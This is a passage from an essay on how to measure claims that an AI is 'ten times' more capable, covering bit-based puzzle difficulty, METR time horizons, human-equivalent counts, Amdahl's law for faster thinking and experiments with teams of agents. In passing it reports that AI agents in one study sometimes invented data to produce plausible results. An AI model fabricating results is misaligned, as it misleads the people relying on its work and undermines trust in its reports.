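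One item interleaves Michelin stars, basic tastes and days of the week: 1 star, sweet, Monday, 2 stars, sour, Tuesday, and so on. The solver sees thirteen terms, which include only four of the five tastes. Qwen3-14B could not continue the sequence unaided, but it could with the hint "5 basic tastes". The hint contributes 31.6 bits and the 1,184 tokens the model used contribute 10.2, for a Kt of 41.8. The number five is the useful part of the hint because it shows that a taste is missing. The most common wrong answer was to repeat "sweet" instead of giving "umami".

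Hernández-Orallo had another model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, write 151 sequences, and he kept the 107 that it could reproduce consistently. He then removed items for which a rival rule was about as simple as the intended one, which left 71. For example, a, b, b, c, c could continue with c, if the nth letter appears n times, or with d, if every letter after a appears twice. Qwen3-14B also had to produce the right continuation from at least one description, since otherwise the item could not be placed on the scale. It did so for 51 items, which he calls certified.

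Twelve language models then had three attempts each to supply the next five terms of each sequence. The rank correlation between Kt and success was −0.79, where −1 would mean that success always fell as Kt rose. So bits do track difficulty for these models. Ten of the models also appear in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, and their scores on the two have a correlation of 0.87. The evidence for Kt in particular is weaker, because counting the characters in a description gives a correlation of nearly −0.7, and the term for running time improves the result by only 0.01.

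A model's score is the difficulty at which it succeeds half the time. Hernández-Orallo reports the range of difficulty over which each model's success rate falls from two-thirds to one-third. The midpoints of these ranges give scores of about 160 bits for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and about 87 bits for Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model.

On this scale Sol scores 1.8 times as high as Haiku. But each additional bit doubles the search, so a problem at Sol's level takes about 2^72 times (a 22-digit number) as much brute-force searching as one at Haiku's. Both figures describe the same test results, so someone could quote 1.8 to play down the difference or 2^72 to impress an audience.

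"Ten times" is just as ambiguous here. Ten times as much searching would add about 3.3 bits (log₂ 10), taking Haiku from 87 bits to about 90. Ten times as many bits would take it to 870, far beyond the 380 bits of the hardest certified item.

There is some reason to prefer the ratio of bits. A different language model would assign different numbers of bits to the same descriptions, so Hernández-Orallo repeated the exercise with two other reference machines, Qwen3-8B and Phi-4-reasoning. In the theory behind the test, moving from one universal computer to another can change the length of the shortest program by up to a fixed number of bits. If every score shifted by the same number of bits, the zero point would be arbitrary and ratios would be meaningless, as they are for temperatures in Celsius or Fahrenheit. To check for such a shift, Hernández-Orallo fitted straight lines between the twelve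 models' scores on different machines. The intercepts were at most 7 bits from zero, and the margin of error included zero each time. Scores with Qwen3-8B were about 1.46 times those with Qwen3-14B. The machines seem to share a zero but use different units, as metres and feet do.

| Reference machine | GPT-5.6 Sol (bits) | Claude Haiku 4.5 (bits) | Ratio | Gap (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 159.5 | 87 | 1.8 | 72.5 |
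| Phi-4-reasoning | 151.5 | 78 | 1.9 | 73.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 238.5 | 120.5 | 2.0 | 118 |

The ratio stays close to two on all three machines, but the gap changes enough that moving from Qwen3-14B to Qwen3-8B multiplies the ratio of search effort by about 50 trillion. This is the free-slope problem again, because stretching a scale changes any ratio calculated from its exponential. The claim that Sol can handle 2^72 times as much searching as Haiku therefore also depends on Qwen3-14B.

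This is only a light check, because all three reference machines are small, two come from the same family, and Sol's score with Qwen3-8B is extrapolated past the hardest item that machine could certify. Even with Qwen3-14B, only ten items lie above 190 bits, and Sol solved two of them on most of its attempts. Ratios also change a lot with small changes in a score near zero. Sol is 18 times as good as OLMo-2-7B, a small open model that scores about 9 bits, but would be 11 times as good if OLMo scored five bits higher.

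Hernández-Orallo tested no people, and nobody knows how many bits a typical person or an expert would score. Ten times a human's score is therefore undefined on this scale for now. A study with human volunteers could measure human scores, at least on sequence puzzles in English that draw heavily on Western culture.

### Length of task

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, does use people to set its scale. It times skilled people on computer tasks and records how often a model completes tasks of each length. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent, according to a curve of the form

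P = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the time a skilled person needs, h is the model's 50 per cent horizon, and b describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer.

Hours have a true zero, so a horizon of ten hours is ten times a horizon of one hour. But this ratio compares task lengths, not the capability of minds. The hours measure how long a person takes to do the task, and the model may finish in minutes. A ten-hour task also isn't necessarily ten times as hard as a one-hour task. Typing up ten hours of interviews takes longer than finding a subtle error in a proof, but far more people can do the typing.

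The multiple can also depend on the success rate required. Suppose that system A has a 50 per cent horizon of one hour and b = 1, while system B has a horizon of ten hours and b = ½. An 80 per cent success rate means odds of 4 to 1. The odds are (h / t)^b, so A reaches 4 to 1 on tasks of 15 minutes and B on tasks of 37.5 minutes. System B is therefore ten times better for a user who needs a 50 per cent success rate, but 2.5 times better for one who needs 80 per cent.

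Ord compares the time horizon to a standard engineering measure, the mean time between failures. If a system makes fatal mistakes at random, at a constant rate per hour of human work, then ten times the horizon means a tenth as many mistakes per hour. Under this assumption, which gives a slightly different curve from METR's, success on one-hour tasks rises as follows.

| Horizon | Success on one-hour tasks |
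|---|---|
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 10 hours | 93.3% |
| 100 hours | 99.3% |
| Infinite | 100% |

An infinite horizon would mean only that the system never failed at the kinds of task in the benchmark, not that it was infinitely intelligent. Ord compares it to the infinity at the event horizon in Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole. Physicists took decades to establish that this infinity came from the coordinates and not from the black hole.

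A system with an infinite horizon might still lack abilities that METR's tasks don't test. Ord mentions creativity, learning on the job and learning from few examples. Another system might solve much harder computer problems than the first, with much less computing power. So the horizon has no upper limit, but it measures reliability on a fairly narrow range of work, and that reliability has a natural maximum.

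The current practical limit is much lower. Ord notes that METR's longest tasks take humans 16 hours and that METR says its current tests can't estimate longer horizons. These tests therefore can't confirm that a model is ten times better than one with a two-hour horizon, because that would require measuring a 20-hour horizon.

### How many people it would take

Another approach is to ask how many people would match a system on a stated task, and how long they would need. In 2023 the AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed the notation (t,n)-AGI for a system that outperforms n human experts working together for time t on most cognitive tasks. A (one day, 1)-AGI beats one expert who has a day for each task, and a (one year, 1,000)-AGI beats a team of a thousand experts who have a year.

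Ten times as many people and ten times as many days both give ten times the person-days, but they are not equivalent. One expert with ten days can learn an unfamiliar subject, while ten experts with one day can cover ten subjects they already know. Depending on the task, a system might beat the lone expert and lose to the team, or the reverse. Saying only that a system is worth ten people therefore leaves out how long the people have.

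*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), describes superintelligence as, at a minimum, a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years. That is at least 100,000 person-years, about the effort of an entire specialised research field or a large corporation. The system must also work faster, "say by a factor of 10 or more", so that it finishes a ten-year project within a year, and it must do this across virtually all areas of human activity. DeepMind's earlier definition required only that a system outperform every individual.

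The imaginary experts are limited to the technology and textbooks of 2010. Genewein and colleagues added this condition because better tools make people more capable, which keeps raising any standard based on human performance. Without this limit, a large enough group could build a superintelligence and have it solve the problem, so no system could ever count as superhuman.

This definition gives a clear "ten times" for speed. The rest of it sets a threshold, and passing that threshold doesn't show how far a system exceeds the experts. Nobody can run the comparison directly, because it would require isolating ten thousand experts for a decade with the software of 2010. Genewein and colleagues present the definition as informal, but it is far more specific than most claims about superintelligence.

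A further difficulty with human equivalents is that they may not exist. Suppose that each person has an independent chance p of solving a problem, and that everybody can recognise the right answer once somebody has it. The chance that at least one of n people solves it is 1 − (1 − p)^n. To match a system that succeeds with probability P, the group needs

n = ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − p)

people, rounded up.

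| One person's chance | To match 50% | To match 90% | To match 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 people | 22 people | 44 people |
| 1% | 69 people | 230 people | 459 people |
| 0.1% | 693 people | 2,302 people | 4,603 people |
| 0% | no number | no number | no number |

When a system improves from 90 to 99 per cent, the number of people needed to match it doubles, but its odds rise elevenfold, from 9 to 99. So even when some number of people can match the system, that number gives a different multiple from the odds.

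In the bottom row, p is zero, so the formula would require dividing by zero. A thousand people who can each jump 1.5 metres will not clear a bar at 2 metres, however many tries they have. A group of any size would also fail to find a proof that depends on an idea none of its members would ever have, or to make a decision within a twentieth of a second. In such cases it makes no sense to describe a system as equivalent to some number of people.

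Even if no number of people can match a system, the system may not be vastly superior. If one athlete can clear 2.01 metres and all the others can manage 1.99, no number of them can match her with the bar at 2 metres, but any one of them can with the bar a centimetre lower. The number of people needed to match a system therefore applies only to a particular task at a particular level of difficulty, and a small change in either can take it from one to infinity.

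Genewein and colleagues reduce this problem by letting the human side pick either the best individual or a group of the best size from the entire population. A larger population is more likely to include someone who can meet the required standard. Their definition still applies to problems that no group of people could solve, because it only requires the system to outperform people.

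## Thinking ten times faster

Bostrom's simplest example of a speed superintelligence is a whole brain emulation, a computer model detailed enough to think as a particular person does. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) quotes his description of an emulation that runs 10,000 times as fast as a brain, reads a book in seconds and finishes a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times the speed of a brain, an emulation would do a thousand years of intellectual work in a working day.

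Bostrom's figure for reading a book is about right. Book Reading Time's *Superintelligence* page estimates that his own book takes 5 hours 45 minutes to read at 250 words a minute, which would be about two seconds at 10,000 times human speed. Bostrom also imagines the emulation watching a friend's teacup fall for several hours, which is a little too long. A cup falls one metre in 0.45 seconds, which the emulation would experience as 75 minutes.

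A factor of ten is much less dramatic. Bostrom's book takes 35 minutes to read, and the cup seems to fall for four and a half seconds. That is long enough to decide how to catch it, but the arm still has less than half a second to move. A working year of thought, about 2,000 hours, takes 200 hours. That is about five weeks of office hours, or a little over eight days for a machine that never stops.

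The argument for much higher speeds is based on hardware. *Superintelligence 5* reports that Bostrom's chapter puts digital components at about ten million times the speed of neurons. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, from If Anyone Builds It, supposes that a digital brain needs a thousand steps in a row each time a neuron fires, which still leaves it 10,000 times faster than a person. This calculation shows that transistors switch fast enough, but nobody has built such a brain. Today's language models are usually limited more by moving data in and out of memory than by how fast transistors switch.

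The computer scientist Yorick Wilks (2019) doubted that speed has much to do with intelligence. He argued that engineers can always get more speed by running processors in parallel, whereas recognising a pattern depends on retrieving the right thing from memory. He was wrong about the processors, because adding more of them doesn't shorten steps that have to happen one after another, as the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967. Amdahl's argument also applies to a fast mind that has to wait for slower events in the world.

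### Thinking and waiting

Suppose a task takes a person ten days, nine of thinking and one of waiting for a delivery. Someone who thinks ten times as fast needs 0.9 days for the thinking, but the delivery still takes a day. The whole task takes 1.9 days, so the overall speedup is about 5.3 times.

In general, let p be the share of the original time that goes on thinking, and let s be the factor by which thinking speeds up. The thinking now takes p / s of the original time and the waiting still takes 1 − p. Dividing the old time by the new gives Amdahl's law:

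speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

As s grows without limit, p / s shrinks to nothing and the speed-up approaches 1 / (1 − p).

| Share of the task that is thinking | Speed-up if thinking is 10 times faster | Speed-up if thinking takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.11 |

For a task that is half waiting, thinking ten times faster already brings most of the gain that any speed could bring. Even when a task is 90 per cent thinking, a second factor of ten saves much less time than the first. The first cuts a ten-day task to 1.9 days, and the second cuts it to 1.09 days, a further speed-up of only 1.7 times.

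Amdahl's law assumes that the task stays the same, but a fast thinker can often change it. An engineer who has to wait a day for each test might plan more carefully and run fewer tests. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated how much such adjustments matter in AI research. He started from a figure in *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's account of how AI is speeding up the company's work. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

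Kwa assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI doesn't help with the other half. If research needed code and other work in fixed proportions, Amdahl's law would apply. Researchers who no longer had to code could do at most twice as much other work, so they could use at most twice as much code. They produced eight times as much, and Kwa infers that extra code can partly make up for a shortage of other work. He used a standard economic model in which research output is the square root of the product of code and other work. Eight times the code gives √8, or about 2.8 times the research. In the same model, coding ten times faster would give √10, or about 3.2 times the research, compared with 1.8 under Amdahl's law.

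Others at METR disagree with Kwa's modelling, and his inference fails if much of the new code is useless, a possibility he takes seriously. His estimate falls to about 2 if AI writes more lines to do the same job and speeds up important code less than unimportant code. Anthropic also says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. So Amdahl's law can be too pessimistic when people can rearrange the work, but even under the optimistic model, a factor of ten becomes about three.

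### Three things called speed

"Speed" can mean the rate at which a system produces words, the time it takes to finish a task, or the time it takes to react to an opponent. A system can be fast by one of these measures and slow by another.

AI is furthest ahead of people in how fast it writes. In autumn 2026, Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* listed most of the leading models at about 55 to 140 tokens per second, and the fastest model, Celeris-1, at 1,663. A token is about three-quarters of an English word, so a model that produces 80 tokens per second writes about 3,600 words a minute. That is 14 times the typical reading speed given by Book Reading Time, and people write more slowly than they read.

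Tokens per second are a poor guide to how long an answer takes. Claude Opus 5.5 produces 80 tokens per second on its lowest setting and 97 on its highest. But a full answer takes about 11 seconds on the lowest setting and 649 on the highest, where the model reasons at length before it answers.

Several studies have compared how long AI agents and people take to finish a task. An AI agent here is a system that uses software tools to work through a task in many steps. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) compared agents with 48 workers who had relevant experience, using 16 tasks such as checking attendance records and designing a company's web page. The agents took 88.3 per cent less time, making them about 8.5 times as fast. But they did worse work, and they sometimes invented data to produce a plausible result.

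How much faster an AI system is than a person depends on how the
speedup is measured. AgentSLR carries out stages of systematic reviews, which gather and compare the existing studies on a question. *Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis with Epidemiological Systematic Reviews* (2026) reports that it took 20 hours per disease-causing organism, compared with an estimated 385 hours of human labour, making it 19 times as fast. Because it ran day and night, it finished in less than one calendar day what would take a person 48 eight-hour working days, a factor of 58. It was 118 times as fast at one stage, screening the full text of articles. All these figures compare it with one person working alone, and ten reviewers sharing the work could have finished in about five days.

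Audit work gives similar figures. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026) reports median times of 7 to 12 minutes for agents on tasks that would take auditors an estimated 2 to 12 hours, so the agents were at least ten times as fast. The estimate excludes the time senior staff would spend reviewing and correcting the work. Anthropic reports that Claude took about two hours to find out why a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs and to confirm a fix. The company estimates that this would normally take two to three days, which makes Claude 8 to 12 times as fast if a day is eight hours. But Anthropic chose the example itself, and people are poor judges of how much time AI saves. Kwa cites a METR trial with early-2025 tools in which AI made software developers about 20 per cent slower, though they believed it had made them about 20 per cent faster.

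### Where the time goes

An agent that thinks quickly may spend most of its time waiting for its tools. *Business Compromise Detection with Agentic AI and LLM-driven Knowledge Discovery* (2026) describes an agent that checks business accounts for signs of compromise. Over 330 reviews, it averaged 175 seconds and about 740 tokens per review. At 80 tokens per second, writing them would take about nine seconds, or 5 per cent of the total. By Amdahl's law, a model that wrote ten times faster would finish the review only 1.05 times as fast. Most of the delay came from using tools one after another, so running several at once would help far more.

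Limits on computing can have the same effect. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), five AI research agents each worked for between 6.5 and 11.7 hours to draft a paper. One spent another 6.3 hours waiting because it had used up its allowance, so it was idle for at least a third of the total time.

Human review adds a delay that faster models make worse. Anthropic found that as AI produced more code, the people checking it became a new bottleneck. The software developer Armin Ronacher describes the same problem in open-source projects, where volunteers review strangers' proposed changes. One project, Pi, now automatically closes proposals from people its maintainers don't already trust. In the study by Wang and colleagues, workers who used AI for parts of their usual routine became 24.3 per cent more efficient, while those who used it to automate the work became 17.7 per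 cent slower, largely because they had to check and debug the results.

### Reacting to an opponent

Response time hardly matters for most uses of AI agents. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) examined 20 deployed systems in detail and found that only five had to respond in real time. For the others, a wait of several minutes was acceptable, since giving the task to a colleague would take more than ten times as long. But developers of voice assistants named delay as their biggest problem, because callers expect answers at the pace of conversation.

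In a contest, the value of a tenfold speed-up depends on how fast the opponent is. Suppose a defender needs one hour to close a gap and an attacker needs five hours to get through it. The attacker fails, but at ten times the speed, they would need only half an hour and succeed. An attacker who needs 20 hours would still fail at ten times the speed, and one who needs 30 minutes already succeeds without the speed-up. In some races, such as between traders competing for the same price, a much smaller speed advantage can be enough.

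A slow thinker can also react quickly by thinking in advance. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of someone stealing chewing gum from Target, an American retail chain. The company as a whole takes months to decide anything, but an employee can stop the thief at once because the company has already worked out its procedures and put someone there to follow them. This works well against shoplifting, which every shop expects, but less well against an attack nobody has foreseen.

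### Whether speed alone is enough

The argument that speed alone would let a mind solve a given problem in time has three premises:

1. More thinking time solves more problems.
2. The problem lies within the thinker's reach.
3. The world does not impose the wait.

Thinking for longer generally improves results, but the gains can run out quickly. Claude Opus 5.5 takes about five times as long to answer on its highest setting as on the one below, and its score on Artificial Analysis' combined index of test results rises from 57 to 58. Claude Fable 5.1 takes almost three times as long on its highest setting as on the one below, and its score falls from 50 to 49.

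The second premise is harder to judge. Suppose a mediocre chess player gets ten times the usual time on her clock against a grandmaster. This is a fair test of speed only if the grandmaster doesn't think during the extra time.

A mediocre chess player would play better than usual if she had 15 hours instead of 90 minutes. She could check every move for simple oversights, such as leaving her queen undefended. She could also look slightly further ahead. If she considers three plausible moves at every turn, each further turn triples the number of positions she has to examine, so ten times the time lets her look about two more turns ahead (log₃ 10 ≈ 2.1), one for each player. She would still have a mediocre player's judgement of whether the positions she reaches favour her.

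Simultaneous exhibitions come close to testing this. A grandmaster who plays thirty amateurs at once spends about a thirtieth of the session on each game, so each amateur has roughly thirty times as long to think, yet the grandmaster usually wins most of the games. So it seems very likely that our player would beat many opponents of her own standard but still lose to the grandmaster.

Chess is finite, so in principle she could find the best move by working through every continuation on paper. But chess has more than 10^44 possible positions. At one per second, she would need over 10^26 times the age of the universe, and thinking ten times faster would only reduce that to 10^25 times. In general, a tenfold speed-up lets a thinker finish sooner when they could already solve a problem in the time available. The only problems it adds are those that would have taken them up to ten times that long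 at normal speed.

A better objection is that she could use the time to learn. A mind running ten times as fast could fit ten years of study into one, and could then solve some problems that it couldn't at the start. How many depends on the mind, since plenty of club players have studied chess for decades without becoming masters. It also depends on access to books, opponents or experiments, which even a fast mind may have to wait for.

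The third premise fails whenever progress has to wait for outside events. Anthropic points out that greater intelligence can't reveal what a drug does over decades of use or bring forward an election date set by the constitution. Laboratory work also has to wait for cells to grow. In such cases, a fast mind can prepare for the result or look for a way to avoid the wait, but it can't get the result itself sooner.

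Other waits exist only because people choose them, and people can drop them if they accept the consequences. In an experiment in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), reviewers checked drafts from an AI that made errors in 30 per cent of cases. They looked at the underlying records in all 40 reviews when told the true error rate, but in only 11 of 40 when told it was 3 per cent. Across the whole experiment, 16 errors got through, all in reviews where the reviewer had not looked at a record that exposed the mistake.

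A hospital or a bank has good reason to accept delays for checking. An attacker who loses little by failing has much less reason to, so faster thinking may help some attackers more than it helps defenders. That advantage shrinks if a failed attempt alerts the defender.

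## Ten times as many minds

Hiring more people gets more thinking done without making anyone think faster. Bostrom's collective superintelligence, which is made up of many smaller intellects, is an extreme version of this. It suits tasks that divide into parts its members can work on at the same time and check separately. Ten translators can each take 30 pages of a 300-page manual and finish in little more than a tenth of the time one translator would need. Ten novelists could not write a good novel this way, because each chapter depends on the ones before it.

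Even a task that divides well needs coordination. Two people have one line of communication between them, ten people have 45, and a hundred have 4,950. The software engineer Fred Brooks argued in 1975 that adding people to a late software project makes it later, partly because experienced staff have to stop work to train the newcomers.

### What digital copies add

Genewein and colleagues point out that a digital copy of an AI system can include its memory as well as its code, so the copy starts with everything the original has learned. A hospital that wants ten times as many surgeons has to wait many years for them to qualify, while a company with one capable AI only needs more computers. It can train a specialist once, run thousands of copies while there is demand, and halt them afterwards without losing anything. Identical copies can also pool what they learn by averaging the changes to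 their parameters, which people can't do with their brains.

Copies are also getting cheaper to run. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls by a factor of at least four each year. At that rate, the same budget would pay for ten times as many copies after about 20 months.

But copies also inherit the original's blind spots, so if one copy overlooks a possibility, the others probably will too. How much this matters depends on how the group combines its members' work.

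### Searching for an answer

The simplest case is a search in which anyone can recognise the answer once somebody finds it. The formula from the discussion of human equivalents, 1 − (1 − p)^n, gives these results for ten independent searchers.

| One searcher's chance | Chance with ten searchers | Multiple |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | none |
| 1% | 9.6% | 9.6 |
| 10% | 65% | 6.5 |
| 30% | 97% | 3.2 |

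Ten independent searchers are almost ten times as likely to succeed as one if each has only a small chance of success. If each has a 30 per cent chance, ten are only about three times as likely to succeed as one, although the chance of failure falls from 70 per cent to 3 per cent.

Now suppose the searchers are copies that can't solve half of the problems, and that each copy has a 60 per cent chance of solving any problem in the other half. Each copy still succeeds 30 per cent of the time. Ten copies will solve nearly all of the second half and none of the first, so they succeed about 50 per cent of the time, rather than the 97 per cent they would reach if their failures were independent. A hundred copies would also succeed about 50 per cent of the time. If the copies always did exactly the same thing, ten would be no better than one.

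### Taking a vote

Often nobody in a group can recognise the right answer, so the group has to vote. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet showed that if each judge is independently right more than half the time, adding judges makes the majority more likely to be right. If eleven judges are each right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 75 per cent of the time. Those odds are about 3 to 1, compared with 1.5 to 1 for a single judge, so having eleven times as many judges doubles the odds. If each judge is right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority of eleven is right about 25 per cent of the time.

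Shared mistakes limit what voting can do. Suppose a judge gets 70 per cent of straightforward questions right but only 30 per cent of misleading ones, and a quarter of the questions are misleading. Each judge is right 60 per cent of the time overall. A majority vote of eleven judges is right 71 per cent of the time, and a vote of a million would be right 75 per cent of the time, because it would get every straightforward question right and every misleading one wrong. *Odds Law* (2026) proves the general result that adding voters can't correct a committee's errors in situations that mislead most of its members.

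Statisticians express the loss as an effective number of judges:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between any two judges' errors, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. If n judges err independently, the variance of the share of correct votes is proportional to 1/n. Correlation multiplies that variance by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, so the vote varies as much as it would with a smaller number of independent judges. As n grows, this effective number approaches 1/ρ.

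| Correlation | 10 judges | 100 judges | 1,000 judges | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | none |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

Language models' errors can be even more strongly correlated than in the bottom row. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) tested three agents that decide how bets on real events turned out. Each was right about 82 per cent of the time. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 91 per cent of the time, but voting raised accuracy by only one percentage point. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.53 to 0.69, which makes the three agents equivalent to about 1.3 to 1.5 independent ones. Often all three were wrong because of the same ambiguous or misleading evidence.

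A majority vote can also do worse than the group's best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but if 15 people guessed at random on a test with four options per question, at least one would be right 98.7 per cent of the time. The 98.4 per cent figure is therefore weak evidence for the paper's conclusion that the group "knows" the answer but can't extract it by voting.

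Using different models instead of copies should help, but perhaps less as the models improve. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) cites two earlier studies which found that different models make correlated errors, and that the correlations are stronger among more capable models.

Discussion does not necessarily help either. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, had up to 30 copies of small language models answer questions, read one another's answers and revise their own. On mathematical word problems, 30 copies that revised without seeing the others' answers gave about as much variety as six independent agents. After a debate, their variety matched that of 1.8 independent agents. Less variety isn't bad in itself, since copies that all reach the right answer have none. But the debating teams did no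 better than teams whose members reconsidered only their own answers. Of the changes Bertalanič and Fortuna tried, only mixing models from different developers raised the limit on how many independent agents a team could match in variety.

### Sharing out research

Research doesn't fit either model well, because a research group needs many discoveries, not one answer. The economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 that the output of L researchers is proportional to L^λ, other things being equal. The exponent λ is at most 1, and a lower value means researchers duplicate more of one another's work or spend more effort coordinating. Ord uses this model in his study of AI that improves AI.

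| λ | Output with ten times the staff | Staff needed for ten times the output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 times | 10 times |
| 0.7 | 5 times | 27 times |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 100 times |
| 0 | no change | impossible |

These values of λ are only illustrations, but a simple example shows how duplication produces them. Suppose ten researchers have ten equally promising ideas to try. If they agree on who tries what, they cover all ten, so λ is 1. If each independently picks an idea at random, they cover 6.5 on average, and λ is about 0.8. If they are identical copies that all prefer the same idea, they cover only one, and λ is zero.

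Copying can therefore lead to more duplicated work, but a shared memory can prevent it. Copies that check a shared list of what each one is trying could cover all ten ideas more reliably than ten human laboratories that keep their plans secret.

A single researcher who works ten times as fast won't unknowingly repeat her own work, and she can use the result of her first idea to choose her second. This is one reason to count people and time separately, as Ngo's (t,n)-AGI does. In Jones's model, though, ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which slows a fast researcher as well as a large group.

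### Kasparov against the World

In 1999 more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries played a single game of chess against Garry Kasparov, then the world's highest-rated player. They chose each move by online vote. Three years earlier, another champion, Anatoly Karpov, had easily beaten a crowd of online voters, so the organisers at Microsoft gave the World team more structure. Kasparov had 12 hours for each move, while the World team had 36, which included time for four experts aged 14 to 19 to recommend moves and for everyone to discuss them on a forum.

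One of the four, 15-year-old Irina Krush, collected the forum's analysis into a tree of moves and replies. The tree reduced duplicated effort and helped people agree on a move. For its tenth move, the World played one that Krush had found and that appeared in no recorded game. The voters followed her recommendation on every move from then until the fiftieth.

Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months, and wrote that he had never put as much effort into any other game. Later computer analysis showed that the World could still have drawn on its 54th move. Three of the four experts recommended moves that would have held the draw, but thousands of voters trusted the fourth, Krush, and chose her move, which lost. Their trust in her had kept the team organised earlier in the game.

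The game shows that a well-organised crowd can play far better than its typical member. Karpov's easy win over another crowd suggests that numbers alone were not the reason. But a single game can't show how much 50,000 ordinary players add. The World had help from chess programs and Russian grandmasters, and a few dozen dedicated people did most of the analysis. Kasparov later admitted that he had read the World's forum throughout the game.

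### Experiments with teams of AI agents

Researchers can run controlled experiments with AI agents that would be impossible with 50,000 chess players. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested 260 combinations of task, model and team structure, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

- independent teams, whose members work separately before a final step joins their results without comparing them;
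- centralised teams, in which a lead agent assigns the work and checks it;
- decentralised teams, whose members debate as equals;
- hybrid teams, which have a lead agent but also let members talk to one another.

The effect of using a team depended heavily on the task. The changes below are relative to the single agent's success rate.

| Task | Single agent | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
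|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +6% | −11% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39% | −70% |

On a sixth set of tasks, which involved typing commands into a computer, independent teams did 2 per cent better than a single agent and centralised teams did 19 per cent worse. Across all the experiments, teams did 0.3 per cent worse on average.

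Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One can read a company's official filings while another follows regulatory news and a third looks at its operations. The planning tasks involved making objects in the video game Minecraft, where each step depends on the last. In one example, a single agent looked up the recipe for a wall, laid out the materials and made it in three steps. A centralised team split the recipe, inventory and crafting among three agents, although the first two jobs needed almost no work.

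Kim and colleagues also found that teams tended to do worse than a single agent when that agent succeeded more than about 45 per cent of the time on its own. There was then little left to gain, and coordination still added overhead.

The paper reports that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times, but this is an estimate of the extra work that errors cause, based on transcripts of the agents' reasoning. Independent teams failed 63 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent for single agents, or about 1.2 times as often.

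A bigger limitation is that Kim and colleagues gave each team the same total computing budget as a single agent, about 4,800 tokens per trial, so each member had only a fraction of it. This is a fair test of whether to split a fixed budget, but we can learn little from it about adding nine more agents with full budgets of their own.

Several experiments in 2026 varied team size. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* compared teams with Amdahl's law, which limits the gain from adding agents in the same way as the gain from speeding them up. As the law predicts, adding agents generally helped most on the tasks that were easiest to divide, though results varied between models. In *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?*, larger teams generally did better on research tasks, but with one model a team of three beat a team of five. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* found that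 agents building web applications each used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight.

A team of agents doesn't always outperform a single agent, even with more computing. In *Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026), a team had two to three times the computing of a single agent, and both scored 0.739.

*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a test of ten times as many minds. Each agent ran on a fairly small model, Qwen3.8-27B, and had 12 hours to work on a task, so ten agents had ten times the computing time of one. The 12 tasks ranged from designing structures to writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check, and each had an automatic scorer. Team members could post notes on a shared forum, and a team's score was its members' best result.

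The average team of ten scored 1.1 to 6.6 times as high as the average single agent, depending on the task. Most of these ratios would change under a different scoring system. But three tasks involved speeding up code for graphics chips, and ratios of speed are meaningful however the task is scored. On those, teams of ten produced code that ran 1.8 to 1.9 times as fast, on average, as a single agent's.

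Some of the gain came from having ten attempts, and some from sharing. On a task of classifying items in a network, one agent scored 52.1 on average. The best of ten agents working separately scored 69.1, and a team of ten scored 79.0. Teams also did better than the best of ten separate agents on seven of the other eleven tasks.

Increasing the number of agents from ten to 100 helped only when they were split into separate teams. On the four tasks where Wang and colleagues tried a single team of 100, it did 8 to 30 per cent worse than the best of ten separate teams of ten. It also did worse than a team of 64.

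They explain this with a simple model. If scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the best of N independent attempts has an expected score of

μ + σ × a(N)

where a(N) is 1.54 for ten attempts, 2.51 for a hundred and 3.24 for a thousand. On the IQ scale, the top scorer among ten random people would average 123, among a hundred people 138, and among a thousand people 149. Each additional factor of ten adds less than the one before.

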